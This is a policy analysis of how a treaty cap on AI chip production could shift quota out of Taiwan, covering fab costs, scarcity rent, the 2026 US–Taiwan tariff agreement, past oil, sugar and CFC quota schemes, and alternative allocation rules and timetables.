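A fab with very little quota might not make enough AI chips to improve. No published study seems to have measured the minimum, but rough calculations suggest it depends on what else the fab makes.

Engineers improve a process by changing one step on some wafers and comparing their yield with that of unchanged wafers. To detect a fall in defect density from 0.10 to 0.09 using large AI dies, they would need about 1,400 dies from each group, which is 24 wafers, or about one standard batch. In practice they would need more, because wafers in the same batch often share faults.

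Even a small quota would allow many such tests. A place with 5% of the illustrative cap of 5 million chips could make 250,000 chips a year. At 18 chips per wafer, it would process nearly 1,200 wafers a month, or about 46 batches.

Learning by doing could still be slow. If costs fall by 20% each time cumulative output doubles, a fab that has made 500,000 chips must make another 500,000 to get the next 20% reduction. That would take two years with a quota of 250,000 chips a year, but 20 years with a quota of 25,000, by which time the process would be obsolete. Knowledge spillovers from other companies would shorten both periods.

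The cost of idle machines is a greater problem. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, named high use of its fabs as a major reason for its profits. If 60% of a full fab's costs are fixed, each wafer would cost 1.6 times as much at half capacity and 2.8 times as much at a quarter. The 1,200 wafers a month in the example would fill only 4% of a fab with a capacity of 30,000. Under such a tight cap, no recipient could run a modern fab on a small AI quota alone.

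TSMC can avoid this problem in Arizona because the same fab makes phone and computer processors. Sales of these processors pay for the machines, and much of what engineers learn about defects from making them also applies to AI dies. Rapidus has few customers, so it would need either a much larger AI quota or orders for other chips.

Packaging lines may require a larger minimum quota than fabs because they have few uses outside AI. A recipient would need enough quota to keep its packaging line busy, or have to share a line with another place outside Taiwan. This favours a few recipients with large quotas over a dozen with small ones, even though a dozen might seem to spread the risk better.

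### What production abroad costs today

TSMC publishes figures on how much its overseas fabs reduce its gross margin, the share of sales left after manufacturing costs. It expected a reduction of 1–2 percentage points for 2025, Taiwan News reported. In October 2026, it estimated a reduction of nearly 2 points for the year and forecast 3–4 points over the next several years, according to the transcript by 张. TSMC had sales of $122 billion in 2025 and expects them to grow by about 44% in 2026. Two percent of 2026 sales would be about $3.5 billion.

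The company-wide figure doesn't reveal how much more it costs to make a chip abroad, because

reduction in TSMC's margin = overseas share of sales × gap between Taiwanese and overseas margins

A 2-point reduction in overall margin would mean that overseas fabs' margin was 20 points lower than in Taiwan if they provided 10% of sales, or 40 points lower if they provided 5%. The reduction could reach the forecast 3–4 points without overseas fabs becoming less efficient. For example, if their share of sales grew from 10% to 20% while the gap narrowed from 20 points to 17.5, the reduction would rise to 3.5 points.

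Some of the extra cost of a new fab abroad comes from starting a new production line, which would also add costs in Taiwan. In July, TSMC expected its new 2-nanometre process, which it uses only in Taiwan, to reduce the company's margin by 3–4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. That is more than the effect of all its overseas fabs combined. TSMC expected the margin on its 3-nanometre process, which went into production in late 2022, to reach the company average only in the second half of 2026. New lines have lower yields at first, and TSMC spreads the cost of their machines over the first several years. The extra cost of a new fab abroad should therefore fall as the fab ages.

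The cost may never fall to Taiwan's level, though. The best historical example is WaferTech, TSMC's first American fab, which it set up in Washington state in 1996 with three customers, Altera, Analog Devices and ISSI. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later said it had been "extremely naive" to expect costs similar to Taiwan's. The company needed four years to get operations working normally, Patel and colleagues report, and the profit margin on identical products remained 20–25% lower than in Taiwan.

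Arizona has some of the same disadvantages. Permits take about twice as long as in Taiwan, and most of TSMC's raw material suppliers have no plants nearby. In Taiwan, TSMC can get almost anything it needs within an hour. It runs its own gas facilities there, but in Arizona it relies on an outside company, Linde. In 2025 a fault at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. Wei expects costs to fall as TSMC builds more fabs on the site, and a larger site should also attract more suppliers.

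Customers pay part of the difference. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* puts the premium for chips from Arizona at roughly 15%. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has given a range of 5–20%, according to Borecraft, which also mentions estimates of up to 30%. Tom's Hardware also gives 25%, but that figure compares the American price after a general increase with the Taiwanese price before it. In October, Wei said that TSMC's prices vary by production site and technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

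A 15% premium would have little effect on the price of an AI chip. If the chip contains $1,000 worth of wafer, the premium adds $150, or 0.5% of a $30,000 price. A 30% premium would add 1%. These figures exclude the cost of packaging abroad, for which there is little evidence so far.

The premium covers only part of the difference in cost, since TSMC accepts a lower margin and taxpayers contribute. In 2024, Fortune reported that TSMC was due to receive $6.6 billion in American grants, $5 billion in loans and a 25% tax credit for its first three Arizona fabs. With this help, the Arizona business earned NT$16.1 billion (about $500 million) after some $1.25 billion in operating losses over four years, according to Borecraft. It did so during a severe chip shortage, when customers were willing to pay more and TSMC could keep the fab full.

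### Who pays when a cap keeps chips scarce

A tight production cap would make a shortage permanent. Buyers would compete for a fixed number of chips, and the price would rise above the cost of making them. The profit a quota holder earns from this difference is called scarcity rent.

In the earlier illustration, a chip costs 1 to make in Taiwan and 1.2 elsewhere, and the cap is 100 chips. Suppose buyers will pay 3 for each chip. The table shows what happens when negotiators move 30 units of quota out of Taiwan.

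| | Share freeze (90 in Taiwan, 10 elsewhere) | Quota moved (60 in Taiwan, 40 elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by buyers | 300 | 300 |
| Cost of production | 102 | 108 |
| Scarcity rent in Taiwan | 180 | 120 |
| Scarcity rent elsewhere | 18 | 72 |
| Total scarcity rent | 198 | 192 |

The price stays at 3 because buyers still want the same 100 chips, so the extra 6 in production costs reduces the quota holders' profits. In an ordinary competitive market, higher costs would eventually raise prices.

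The result is different if the treaty caps wafers and the newer fab has a poor yield. Suppose the number of chips falls from 100 to 83 and buyers still spend 300. The price rises to about 3.6 per chip. The fabs process the same number of wafers and receive the same revenue, so they lose almost nothing, while buyers get 17% fewer chips for the same money.

Scarcity rent could keep even a very inefficient fab profitable. If a chip cost 2.5 to make in a new fab, the owner would still earn 0.5 on each one without a subsidy. That profit would last only while the cap stayed tight. If the treaty parties doubled the cap to 200 chips and buyers still spent 300, the price would fall to 1.5. A fab with costs of 1.2 would remain profitable, while one with costs of 2.5 would lose 1 on every chip. A company considering a fab that would take five years to open would therefore want to know how long the cap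 would stay tight, or ask for a subsidy in case the cap was loosened.

The fab's owner might also not receive the rent. TSMC has raised prices much less than the shortage might allow. Wei told investors in July that the gap between demand and supply was "very big", but that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase. TSMC's gross margin was then 67.7%, and Wei said he envied a memory company's 86%. Huang had said in January that recent price increases had only covered inflation.

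TSMC may become less restrained about pricing. The Next Web's *TSMC does not rule out price rises* reports that Wei told shareholders he would "like" to raise prices, and that TrendForce said in May the company was considering a 15% increase for 3-nanometre wafers. But if TSMC kept its prices low under a cap, Nvidia and other designers would earn much of the rent while TSMC paid the higher costs of its overseas fabs. TSMC would then have little reason to use those fabs unless designers paid a larger premium for chips made there.

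Governments could collect the rent by auctioning the quotas and use part of the money to support new fabs. In the example, the extra cost of moving production is only about 3% of the total rent. The auction revenue could also help a company such as Rapidus, which has no profitable fabs in Taiwan to cover its early losses. But a company sure of its quota and subsidy might not work hard to improve its yield.

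Moving 30 units of quota raises production costs by 6 but reduces the rent earned in Taiwan by 60. If TSMC owns the new fabs, it can keep most of that rent, though Taiwan might still lose tax revenue and jobs. If Intel or Samsung owns them, TSMC loses the rent too.

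## What existing and past quota schemes show about moving production

No government has allocated shares of a cap on AI chips, but several have used quotas to influence where companies make other goods. A 2026 agreement between the United States and Taiwan comes closest, because it ties a company's imports from Taiwan to what it builds in America. Older schemes for oil, sugar and ozone-destroying gases ran long enough to show what happened to production and roughly what it cost.

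### Import rights in exchange for American fabs

Under the agreement, signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in chip, energy and AI production in the United States, and Taiwan is to guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. The United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and promised Taiwanese chipmakers special treatment under future chip tariffs.

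The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* sets out the rule for chips. While a Taiwanese company is building new capacity in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the chip duty. It pays a reduced rate on imports above that amount. After finishing the project, it may import 1.5 times the new capacity duty-free. This is a location-linked quota, in which how much a company may supply from one place depends on what it makes or builds in another.

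The multiple implies a split between the two places. A company with U units of American capacity and a multiple of m may import mU units. If it uses all of both,

American share = U / (U + mU) = 1 / (1 + m)

A multiple of 1.5 gives 40%, and a multiple of 2.5 gives about 29%. The 29% is only notional because it counts a fab that isn't making anything yet. The table tracks a fab with a planned capacity of 100 units.

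| | Made in the US | Duty-free imports | Total | Actual US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During construction | 0 | 250 | 250 | 0% |
| After completion | 100 | 150 | 250 | 40% |

The total is 250 in both cases, so finishing the fab replaces 100 imported units with 100 American ones. A company with cheaper fabs in Taiwan would therefore have a reason to build slowly. The agreement limits this by granting the higher multiple only for an approved construction period.

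Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein, also estimated that TSMC would need 40% of its capacity in the United States to send all its Taiwanese exports there duty-free, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*. TSMC would need less if some of its Taiwanese chips went to other countries. If a fraction x of its Taiwanese output went to the United States, the required American share of capacity would be x / (x + m), where m is the multiple. If half the output went there and the multiple were 1.5, the required share would be 25%.

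TSMC is still far from either figure. It plans to put 30% of its most advanced capacity in Arizona, but the Financial Times, cited by The Decoder, estimates that this equals only about 10% of its current total capacity. If TSMC made 10 of every 100 units in Arizona, 15 units from Taiwan could enter duty-free, about a sixth of what it makes there.

The Commerce Department's fact sheet also doesn't define capacity. It gives no unit, doesn't distinguish new processes from old ones, and doesn't require a company to package its chips in the United States. A company could reach 40% by this measure and still send every die it makes there to Taiwan for packaging. An AI chip quota would need to count finished chips that never pass through Taiwan.

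### A duty that few AI chips pay

The import quota is worth only as much as the duty it saves. At the earlier illustrative price of $18,000 per wafer, a 25% duty on every imported wafer, including those above the quota, would be $4,500 per wafer. Capacity for one more wafer in Arizona would save the duty on that wafer and on 1.5 imported ones, or $11,250 in all. The 15–30% price premium for an Arizona wafer is only $2,700–5,400. If imports above the quota paid a reduced rate of 10%, the saving would fall to $4,500, and some American production would no longer be worthwhile.

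So far, importers pay no duty on most AI chips. President Trump imposed a 25% duty on some advanced chips from 15 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The order, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), covers only chips within two narrow bands of processing performance and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within them, but Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips do not.

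Even a chip within those bands is exempt if it is for an American data centre with more than 100 megawatts of new AI load, or for any of six other uses, such as research, repairs and startups. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid almost no duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026.

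The duty does reach some chips bound for China. *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026) cites a New York Times report that H200s assembled in Taiwan for Chinese buyers travel through the United States so that the government can collect the 25%. The order also rules out the refund importers can normally claim when they re-export goods. For these chips, the duty works more like a charge on sales to China than an incentive to build fabs in America.

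The order anticipated a second phase, with a broader tariff at a "significant" rate and reductions for companies that invest in American production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has promised a broad tariff that would exempt companies committed to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Ma (2026) reports in *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* that he called the planned policy "targeted" in September.

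The broader tariff doesn't seem to have taken effect by early December. By late August, the Commerce Department had not published a government review that was due on 1 July and could end the data-centre exemption, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). After the TSMC ceremony on 4 December, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300% on companies without American plants, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). Separate tariffs that the administration proposed in November exclude chips because Section 232 already covers them, according to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (안, 2026).

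One reason for the delay may be the cost to American buyers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated that ending the data-centre exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs, Stan reports. ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* puts the first-year cost of a 25% tariff on all chips at $58 billion. The narrower measure has the higher estimate, probably because the two studies count different things. Both organisations oppose the tariffs, but even a much lower cost would give a government reason to keep making exceptions, and every exception reduces the value of the import quota.

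### Did the agreement change where TSMC builds?

The Department of Commerce says the agreement led TSMC to add $100 billion to its American plans in July 2026. 张 reports that Trump credited his tariffs at the December ceremony.

Most of TSMC's investment plan predates the agreement. *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026) reports that TSMC started with $12 billion for one Arizona fab in 2020 and had raised its commitment to $165 billion by March 2025. That is 62% of the current $265 billion. Taiwan's deputy premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the $250 billion promised in the agreement was based on companies' existing expansion plans. The agreement therefore can't explain most of TSMC's investment, although the threat of tariffs may have influenced the March 2025 increase, since Trump was already talking about taxing chips.

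Customer demand is the obvious alternative explanation. TSMC's profit in the quarter before the July announcement was 77% higher than a year earlier (Deng 2026, *TSMC pledges extra US$100b for Arizona fab expansion*). In December, C.C. Wei joked to the customers at the ceremony that he had no more wafers to give them. TSMC says it bases investment decisions on market conditions and customers' needs.

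Strong demand explains why TSMC is building so many fabs, but it doesn't explain as well why some of them are in Arizona, where production costs more. American subsidies, tariff threats and customers' worries about Taiwan all favoured Arizona. But TSMC also upgraded its plan for the second Kumamoto fab to 3 nanometres, even though production in Japan earns no import rights under the American deal. This suggests that TSMC would have moved some advanced production abroad anyway. The tariff threat may have made the Arizona plans larger or earlier, but nobody can tell by how much, because the duty exempts most of TSMC's AI chips and demand is so strong.

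The useful part of the agreement for a treaty is its formula, but there is no evidence yet that the formula moves production. A production cap would also work differently from an import quota, because a company that exceeded the cap would break the treaty rather than just pay a duty.

### American oil import quotas, 1959–1973

In 1959 President Eisenhower limited oil imports, arguing that dependence on foreign oil threatened national security. Three years later, Congress carried the legal power he used into Section 232, which is also the legal basis for the chip duty. The government limited most imports east of the Rocky Mountains to about 9% of expected demand at first, and to 12.2% of domestic production from 1962.

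The government gave refiners free import rights, roughly in proportion to the oil they processed, with a more generous rate for small refiners. Foreign oil was cheaper, so by the late 1960s the right to import a barrel was worth about $1.25 to $1.50. Inland refineries that could not easily use foreign oil swapped their rights for domestic oil from coastal refineries. The quotas gave refiners a scarcity rent, much as free AI chip quotas would give chipmakers one.

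A cabinet task force led by Labor Secretary George Shultz reviewed the US oil import quotas in 1970 and estimated that they had cost consumers about $5 billion in 1969, or roughly 0.5% of national output. Much of that money went to American oil producers and holders of import rights, so it was not lost to the economy. The task force concluded that the limits had little connection to national security needs, and a majority recommended replacing them with a tariff. Nixon kept the quotas until 1973, when domestic production could no longer meet demand.

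The quotas kept more production at home for a time, and this was useful in a crisis. When Arab states stopped selling oil to the United States during the 1967 war with Israel, American producers had spare wells and could increase output, so the embargo did little harm. By the embargo of October 1973, the spare capacity was gone and imports supplied about a third of American oil. The ability to produce more at short notice protected the country in 1967, and a high domestic share without spare capacity would have helped less.

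Critics of US oil import quotas called the policy "drain America first", because using domestic oil in peacetime left less of it for an emergency. That objection doesn't apply to chips, because making them doesn't use up a finite reserve, and fab workers get better at it with experience.

Exemptions are a more relevant problem. US oil import quotas exempted oil that arrived overland from Canada or Mexico. Mexican oil came to Brownsville, Texas, by ship, and drivers took it across the border into Mexico and straight back so that it would count as an overland import. Similarly, if a chip quota credited a place for a minor production step, companies could ship nearly finished chips there for the last step while Taiwan still did almost all the work.

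The government also used import rights to get new plants built. In 1965 it granted Phillips Petroleum special rights in return for a petrochemical complex in Puerto Rico, where the government wanted to create jobs, and Phillips built the complex. This deal is a better precedent for location-linked quota than the rest of the programme. However, other oil companies soon asked for similar deals, and petrochemical technology was much easier to move than a leading-edge chip process.

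### European sugar quotas, 1968–2017

The European Community introduced sugar quotas in 1968, along with guaranteed prices. Each country had a quota based largely on its production in the early 1960s, and its government divided the quota among sugar companies. Companies could not move quota to another country, so the scheme came close to freezing each country's share of production. It kept sugar beet factories open for decades in places where beet grew poorly or processing was expensive, including parts of Italy, Greece and Finland.

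These factories survived because the guaranteed price was high. By the early 2000s it was €632 a tonne, about three times the world price. Buyers consumed roughly 16 million tonnes a year at about €400 a tonne above the world price, so they paid some €6–7 billion extra a year. This rough estimate overstates the extra cost, because the world price would have been higher if Europe had exported less subsidised sugar. Scarcity rent under a tight AI chip cap could support costly fabs in the same way.

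In 2006 the European Union cut the guaranteed price of sugar by 36% over four years and offered companies money to give up their quotas. A company that closed and dismantled a factory could receive €730 for each tonne of quota in the first two years, €625 in the third and €520 in the fourth. Companies that kept their quotas paid for the scheme through a levy. The payments fell over time to encourage companies to act early.

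Officials wanted companies to give up about 6 million tonnes of sugar quota, but they gave up only 2.2 million in the first two years. Many companies waited, perhaps hoping their competitors would close first. In 2007 the European Union increased the payments to farmers and warned that it might later cut the remaining quotas without compensation. By the end of the scheme, companies had given up about 5.8 million tonnes, at a cost of more than €5 billion. Ireland stopped making sugar, and Italy gave up about two-thirds of its quota.

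Under a chip cap, Taiwan, like these companies, would hold quota that others wanted it to give up. The sugar reform suggests that a payment works better if quota holders lose out by waiting. But the sugar companies were responding to a threat from an authority that could cut their quotas even if they refused to give them up. No authority has that power over Taiwan, which would not even be a member of the council in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The reform also moved production from expensive places to cheaper ones, while a chip treaty would do the reverse.

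The European Union abolished its remaining sugar quotas in 2017. Production rose by about a fifth in the first season, and the average sugar price fell from about €500 a tonne to little more than €300 by early 2019. Several companies then closed factories, including some in France and Germany, two of the strongest producers. A fab that depended on scarcity rent would face the same danger if a chip cap ended. Sugar factories had been producing long enough to pay for their buildings, but a new fab might lose its quota before it had earned back its cost.

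### Production transfers under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the closest of these schemes to a production cap on AI chips. It limits each country's production of certain gases that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The first limits were percentages of each country's 1986 production, so the treaty began with a kind of share freeze and then reduced the total.

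Article 2 lets one party transfer part of its production limit to another. If country A may make 30 units and country B 70, A can transfer 20 to B, leaving limits of 10 and 90. Their combined production must stay within 100, and both countries must notify the treaty's secretariat of the transfer's terms and duration. At first, this option was open only to countries that made less than 25,000 tonnes of the main CFCs in 1986. A 1990 amendment opened it to all parties.

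The protocol allows such transfers to make production more efficient or to cover shortages when plants close. The second purpose resembles the reason for moving AI chip quota. But the incentives mostly favour concentrating production. As the limits fell, a company with several half-empty plants could save money by closing the smaller ones and moving their production rights to the largest. If negotiators made AI chip quota freely transferable, companies would have the same reason to move it back to Taiwan. The transfer rule is a good model for the paperwork, but an AI chip scheme would need to limit how much quota could return to Taiwan.

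The protocol also let a country add the output of plants that were unfinished in 1986, the base year, to its production for that year. The country had to have contracts for the plants before the treaty was signed in September 1987, provide for them in national legislation before 1987, and complete them by the end of 1990. Its consumption also had to stay below half a kilogram per person. Negotiators included this exception for the Soviet Union, which had new plants in its five-year plan. A chip quota scheme could similarly give quota to fabs under construction in Arizona or Japan, with a contract deadline early enough to exclude projects that companies announced only to gain quota.

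Developed countries had stopped producing CFCs by 1996, except for a few exempt uses, and developing countries had stopped by 2010. There seems to be no separate estimate of what the transfers cost or saved, but the cost of closing plants is better known. In 1999 a fund financed by richer countries agreed to pay China $150 million to end its CFC production, then about 45,000 tonnes a year. That is less than 1% of the $22.6 billion that TSMC might spend on one fab in Texas.

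The low cost is one reason the Montreal Protocol is an encouraging but weak comparison. CFC plants were simple, and chemical companies developed substitutes to sell instead. AI chips have no substitute that would let a country give up its quota so cheaply. The United States also showed a way to recover scarcity rent. It gave existing CFC producers free production allowances, then taxed the gases from 1990, starting at $1.37 a pound.

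### Building a fab is harder than keeping a plant open

None of the older schemes had to create a leading-edge fab. The oil and sugar quotas mostly protected existing plants, and the Montreal Protocol mostly determined which plants would close. Phillips could build its complex in Puerto Rico with technology that many companies had. A country that receives AI chip quota, by contrast, may have to wait five years for a fab and then depend on a few companies to run it.

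Other policies can stop such a project even when tariffs favour it. In a recent case, American export controls undermined an investment in memory chips that American tariffs were meant to attract. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory fabs in New York. Lee reports that it cancelled them after SK Hynix struggled to get American permission to send more equipment to its fab in Dalian, China. Revenue from the Dalian fab was supposed to help pay for the New York fabs.

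SK Hynix is building a high-bandwidth memory plant in Indiana, but has delayed its target for starting mass production from 2028 to the second half of 2029. Any quota allocated to Indiana for 2028 would have gone unused that year. The US–Taiwan agreement allows for such delays by granting import rights while a fab is under construction, but under a production cap those rights would mean more output from Taiwan until the new fab was ready.

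## Writing the allocation rule and its timetable

Negotiators who agree to move quota out of Taiwan still have to decide how fast it moves, who receives it and what happens if a new site is late. Several rules lead to the same planned split after five years, but they differ in who controls the outcome and in how many chips the world loses when a fab opens late.

The examples here start with a cap of 100 units, 90 of them in Taiwan, and run for five years. With the illustrative cap of 5 million chips a year, one unit is 50,000 chips.

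### Cutting Taiwan's share or giving away the growth

The most direct rule lowers Taiwan's share by a fixed number of percentage points each year. With a cut of four points,

Taiwan's quota = (90% − 4% × years elapsed) × cap

and Taiwan has 70% after five years. A gentler rule holds Taiwan at 90 units and gives all growth in the cap to other places, so that

Taiwan's share = 90 / cap

If the cap grows by 5% a year, it reaches about 128 after five years, and Taiwan's share falls to about 71%. If the cap stays flat, Taiwan's share does not change. The table shows Taiwan's quota in year five, with its share in brackets.

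| Rule | Cap stays at 100 | Cap grows 5% a year, to 128 | Cap falls 5% a year, to 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share freeze | 90 (90%) | 115 (90%) | 70 (90%) |
| Cut of four points a year | 70 (70%) | 89 (70%) | 54 (70%) |
| Growth only | 90 (90%) | 90 (71%) | 67 (87%), if Taiwan takes the whole reduction |

If the cap grows 5% a year, the yearly cut in Taiwan's share barely reduces its output, which goes from 90 units to 89 (70% of 128). Taiwan loses 20 units under a flat cap and 36 under a falling one. A falling cap forces absolute cuts even if shares are frozen. It also leaves no growth to allocate, so a growth-only rule would need an extra clause for this case. Even if Taiwan absorbed the whole reduction, it would still have 87% of the total.

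The yearly cut adds little to the world's total cost of making chips. If a chip costs 1 to make in Taiwan and 1.2 elsewhere, moving 20 units raises the cost of 100 chips from 102 to 106. Taiwan's fabs would lose AI orders but could make other chips. TSMC is already converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre wafers, which shows how easily it can reassign a line. However, a cap would remove some of the demand behind that conversion.

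Neither formula specifies who receives the quota. Sharing it in proportion to existing output elsewhere would favour China. If Huawei made 6 of the 10 units outside Taiwan, roughly its share of 2025 sales, China would get 12 of the 20 units that moved and end up with 18% of the cap. The United States would probably refuse, so the rule has to name the recipients, or at least settle China's quota separately.

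The easiest way to defeat a yearly cut is to postpone it. Taiwan's government and TSMC's customers could argue every year that the new sites were not quite ready, and postponing a four-point cut would look harmless each time. It would help to make each cut automatic unless all the main parties agree to stop it.

Growth-only allocation is easier for Taiwan to accept, but it gives the recipients a reason to push for a higher cap. The United States would have fabs waiting for quota and a seat on the council that sets the total. People who want a tight cap would then have to oppose diversification. If they held growth to 2% a year, Taiwan's share would take almost 13 years to fall to 70%.

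Negotiators would also have to explicitly reserve the growth for places outside Taiwan. If it went to whoever was ready first, Taiwan would get most of it. In October TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan and planned volume production for the first half of 2028, according to the transcript by 张. That would be less than two years from announcement to production, compared with nearly five for the second fab in Arizona.

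### Reserves, maximum shares and location-linked quota

A reserve avoids cutting Taiwan's output before anyone can replace it. Negotiators could set aside 20 of Taiwan's 90 units for new sites and lend them back to Taiwan, one year at a time, until a site qualifies:

Taiwan's quota = 70 + unclaimed reserve

Taiwan's share in year five is 70% if new sites claim the whole reserve and 80% if they claim half. Late starters, such as Rapidus or a future European fab, would gain most from the reserve, and they would get nothing from a share freeze. The European Union's carbon market has a similar reserve of free permits for new factories.

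The weakness is that TSMC owns the leading candidate sites. If its Arizona site failed to qualify, TSMC would make the same chips in Taiwan at lower cost, so it would have little reason to hurry. Shrinking the loan each year would correct this, for example by letting Taiwan borrow all of an overdue unit in the first year, half in the second and nothing after that. The missing output would eventually hurt TSMC, but also chip buyers.

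A maximum share limits every place, not just Taiwan:

quota of any one place ≤ maximum share × cap

A 70% cap, phased in over five years, would have the same effect on Taiwan as the four-point cut and would never restrain anyone else. A 40% cap would also stop Arizona from becoming as dominant as Taiwan, but it would require moving 50 units off the island and giving large quotas to at least three places. Negotiators could instead set one cap for Taiwan and a lower one, perhaps 25%, for each other place.

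Governments would then argue about what counts as one place. If every American state counted separately, Arizona and Texas could each receive a full share. If the whole country counted as one, a Texas fab would add no quota, even though it would protect supply against a drought in Phoenix. For a military threat, the sensible unit is the area that one war could disrupt. South Korea and southern Japan might then have to share a limit, which neither government would like.

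Location-linked quota makes Taiwan's output depend on production elsewhere:

Taiwan's output ≤ multiple × output elsewhere

A multiple of 9 keeps Taiwan's share at today's 90%, and a multiple of 2⅓ lowers it to 70%. The import rights in the US–Taiwan agreement use the same idea, with multiples of 2.5 and 1.5. TSMC could earn its own rights because it has advanced fabs both in Taiwan and elsewhere. Samsung and Intel make their AI chips outside Taiwan and could sell TSMC the rights they earned, which would in effect subsidize TSMC's competitors.

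This rule gives TSMC the strongest reason to make its overseas fabs work, but it also makes any shortfall there more damaging. With a multiple of 2⅓, each unit that a fab abroad fails to make also cuts permitted output in Taiwan by 2⅓ units. A strike in Phoenix or a late permit could therefore idle production lines in Tainan, and the host government would gain leverage that it might be tempted to use.

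Companies could also earn rights by making low-performance chips. If the cap counted chips rather than computing power, each outdated processor made at the first Kumamoto fab would entitle TSMC to make 2⅓ of its best chips in Taiwan. The rule would have to set a minimum performance for chips that earn rights.

### Auctions and limits on trading

Governments could instead auction the quota every year. They might sell 70 general permits, valid anywhere, and 30 permits valid only outside Taiwan. In the earlier example, buyers pay 3 for a chip, so a company would bid up to 2 for a general permit and 1.8 for a restricted one. The governments would collect 194, compared with 200 if all the permits were general. The difference of 6 is the yearly cost of the protection, and it would be visible to everyone in the permit prices.

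Governments would also notice from the prices, within one auction, if too few sites outside Taiwan were ready. If fabs at those sites could use only 20 of the 30 outside permits, the price would fall towards zero because there would be more permits than capacity.

The governments running the auction gain the most, since they collect the scarcity rent. A large chipmaker could try to keep rivals out and chip prices high by buying outside permits and leaving them unused. Permits that expire after a year would limit this, as would a deposit that holders forfeit if they make no chips.

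Many quota proposals let companies trade their quotas, so that production goes to whoever can do it most cheaply. For AI chips, that would usually mean Taiwan. Suppose Intel holds one unit of quota and earns 1.8 per chip after costs, while TSMC would earn 2 by making the same chip in Taiwan. TSMC could buy the quota for 1.9, leaving both companies better off. Such trades would continue until Taiwan's fabs filled up or their costs per chip rose to 1.2, the same as Intel's. Under a tight cap, AI chips might use too little of the fabs' capacity for either to happen.

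Each sale would make the world's supply slightly easier to cut off, but neither company would pay for that added risk. If production of 30 units returned to Taiwan, producers would save 6 a year, and the output that could survive an attack would fall from 40 units to 10.

A location limit stops this without banning trade. The authority running the scheme would register a trade only if

Taiwan's share after the trade ≤ Taiwan's limit for that year

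Companies could still move quota from Taiwan to Arizona, or between Arizona and Kumamoto, within the limits on those places, so they would have a reason to find the cheapest site outside Taiwan. The limit has to apply to where a company makes its chips, because TSMC could otherwise shift production from Phoenix to Tainan without selling any quota.

Alaska's crab fisheries have a limit of this kind. Since 2005, boats have had to deliver much of the catch to processors in a particular region, which protects jobs in remote ports such as St Paul. Sea ice sometimes kept boats from reaching those ports, and in 2013 regulators added an emergency exemption. A chip scheme would need a similar exemption. If a power failure closed a fab in Arizona for three months, its owner could lease the quota for use in Taiwan for the rest of the year and get it back automatically in January. If the owner could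 renew the lease indefinitely, production could stay in Taiwan.

### What happens when new sites are late

Suppose the cap is flat and the plan assumes that factories outside Taiwan will make 30 units in year five, but they can make only 20. The table shows what each rule would then allow.

| Rule | Made in Taiwan | Made elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share freeze or growth only | 90 | 10 | 100 |
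| Four-point cut, or maximum share of 70% | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Reserve, with unclaimed units lent to Taiwan | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Location-linked quota, multiple of 2⅓ | 47 | 20 | 67 |
| Auction with 30 outside permits | 70 | 20 | 90 |

The reserve does best here because it leaves as much production outside Taiwan as the stricter rules do, without reducing the world's chip supply. Location-linked quota does worst and seems suitable only after the overseas sites have shown they can produce the chips. Governments that had accepted the cap on the promise of 100 units would not welcome losing a third of them.

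A sensible rule would combine a reserve whose loans shrink each year with a location limit on trades. The yearly cut in loans would then serve as the schedule for releasing the reserve.

### A timetable based on construction records

The schedule depends on how long companies really take to open a fab. TSMC's recent projects vary a great deal.

| Fab | Work under way | Equipment arrives | Volume production |
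|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 2021 | Not published | Late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | By December 2022 | Late 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | April 2025 | September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Kumamoto, second | By October 2025 | Not published | 2028 |
| Tainan, newest 3-nanometre fab | Announced October 2026 | Not published | First half of 2028 |

The slowest steps come after the building is finished. Equipment for the second Arizona fab was due in the last quarter of 2026, by Chen's account, more than a year after the building was complete. According to EMSNow, qualifying the lines and increasing output can then take up to a year, and longer for the most advanced chips, which take more than 1,000 steps to make. By that standard, the third Arizona fab is unlikely to reach volume production before late 2028, and it will use a newer and harder process.

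Announced dates are unreliable, since production can start earlier or later. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) describes how TSMC postponed full production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025 because of a labour dispute. Volume production began in late 2024, ahead of the revised date. The second fab was also delayed. A treaty that relied on TSMC's 2022 announcement would have given the second fab quota in 2026, before most of its machines arrived.

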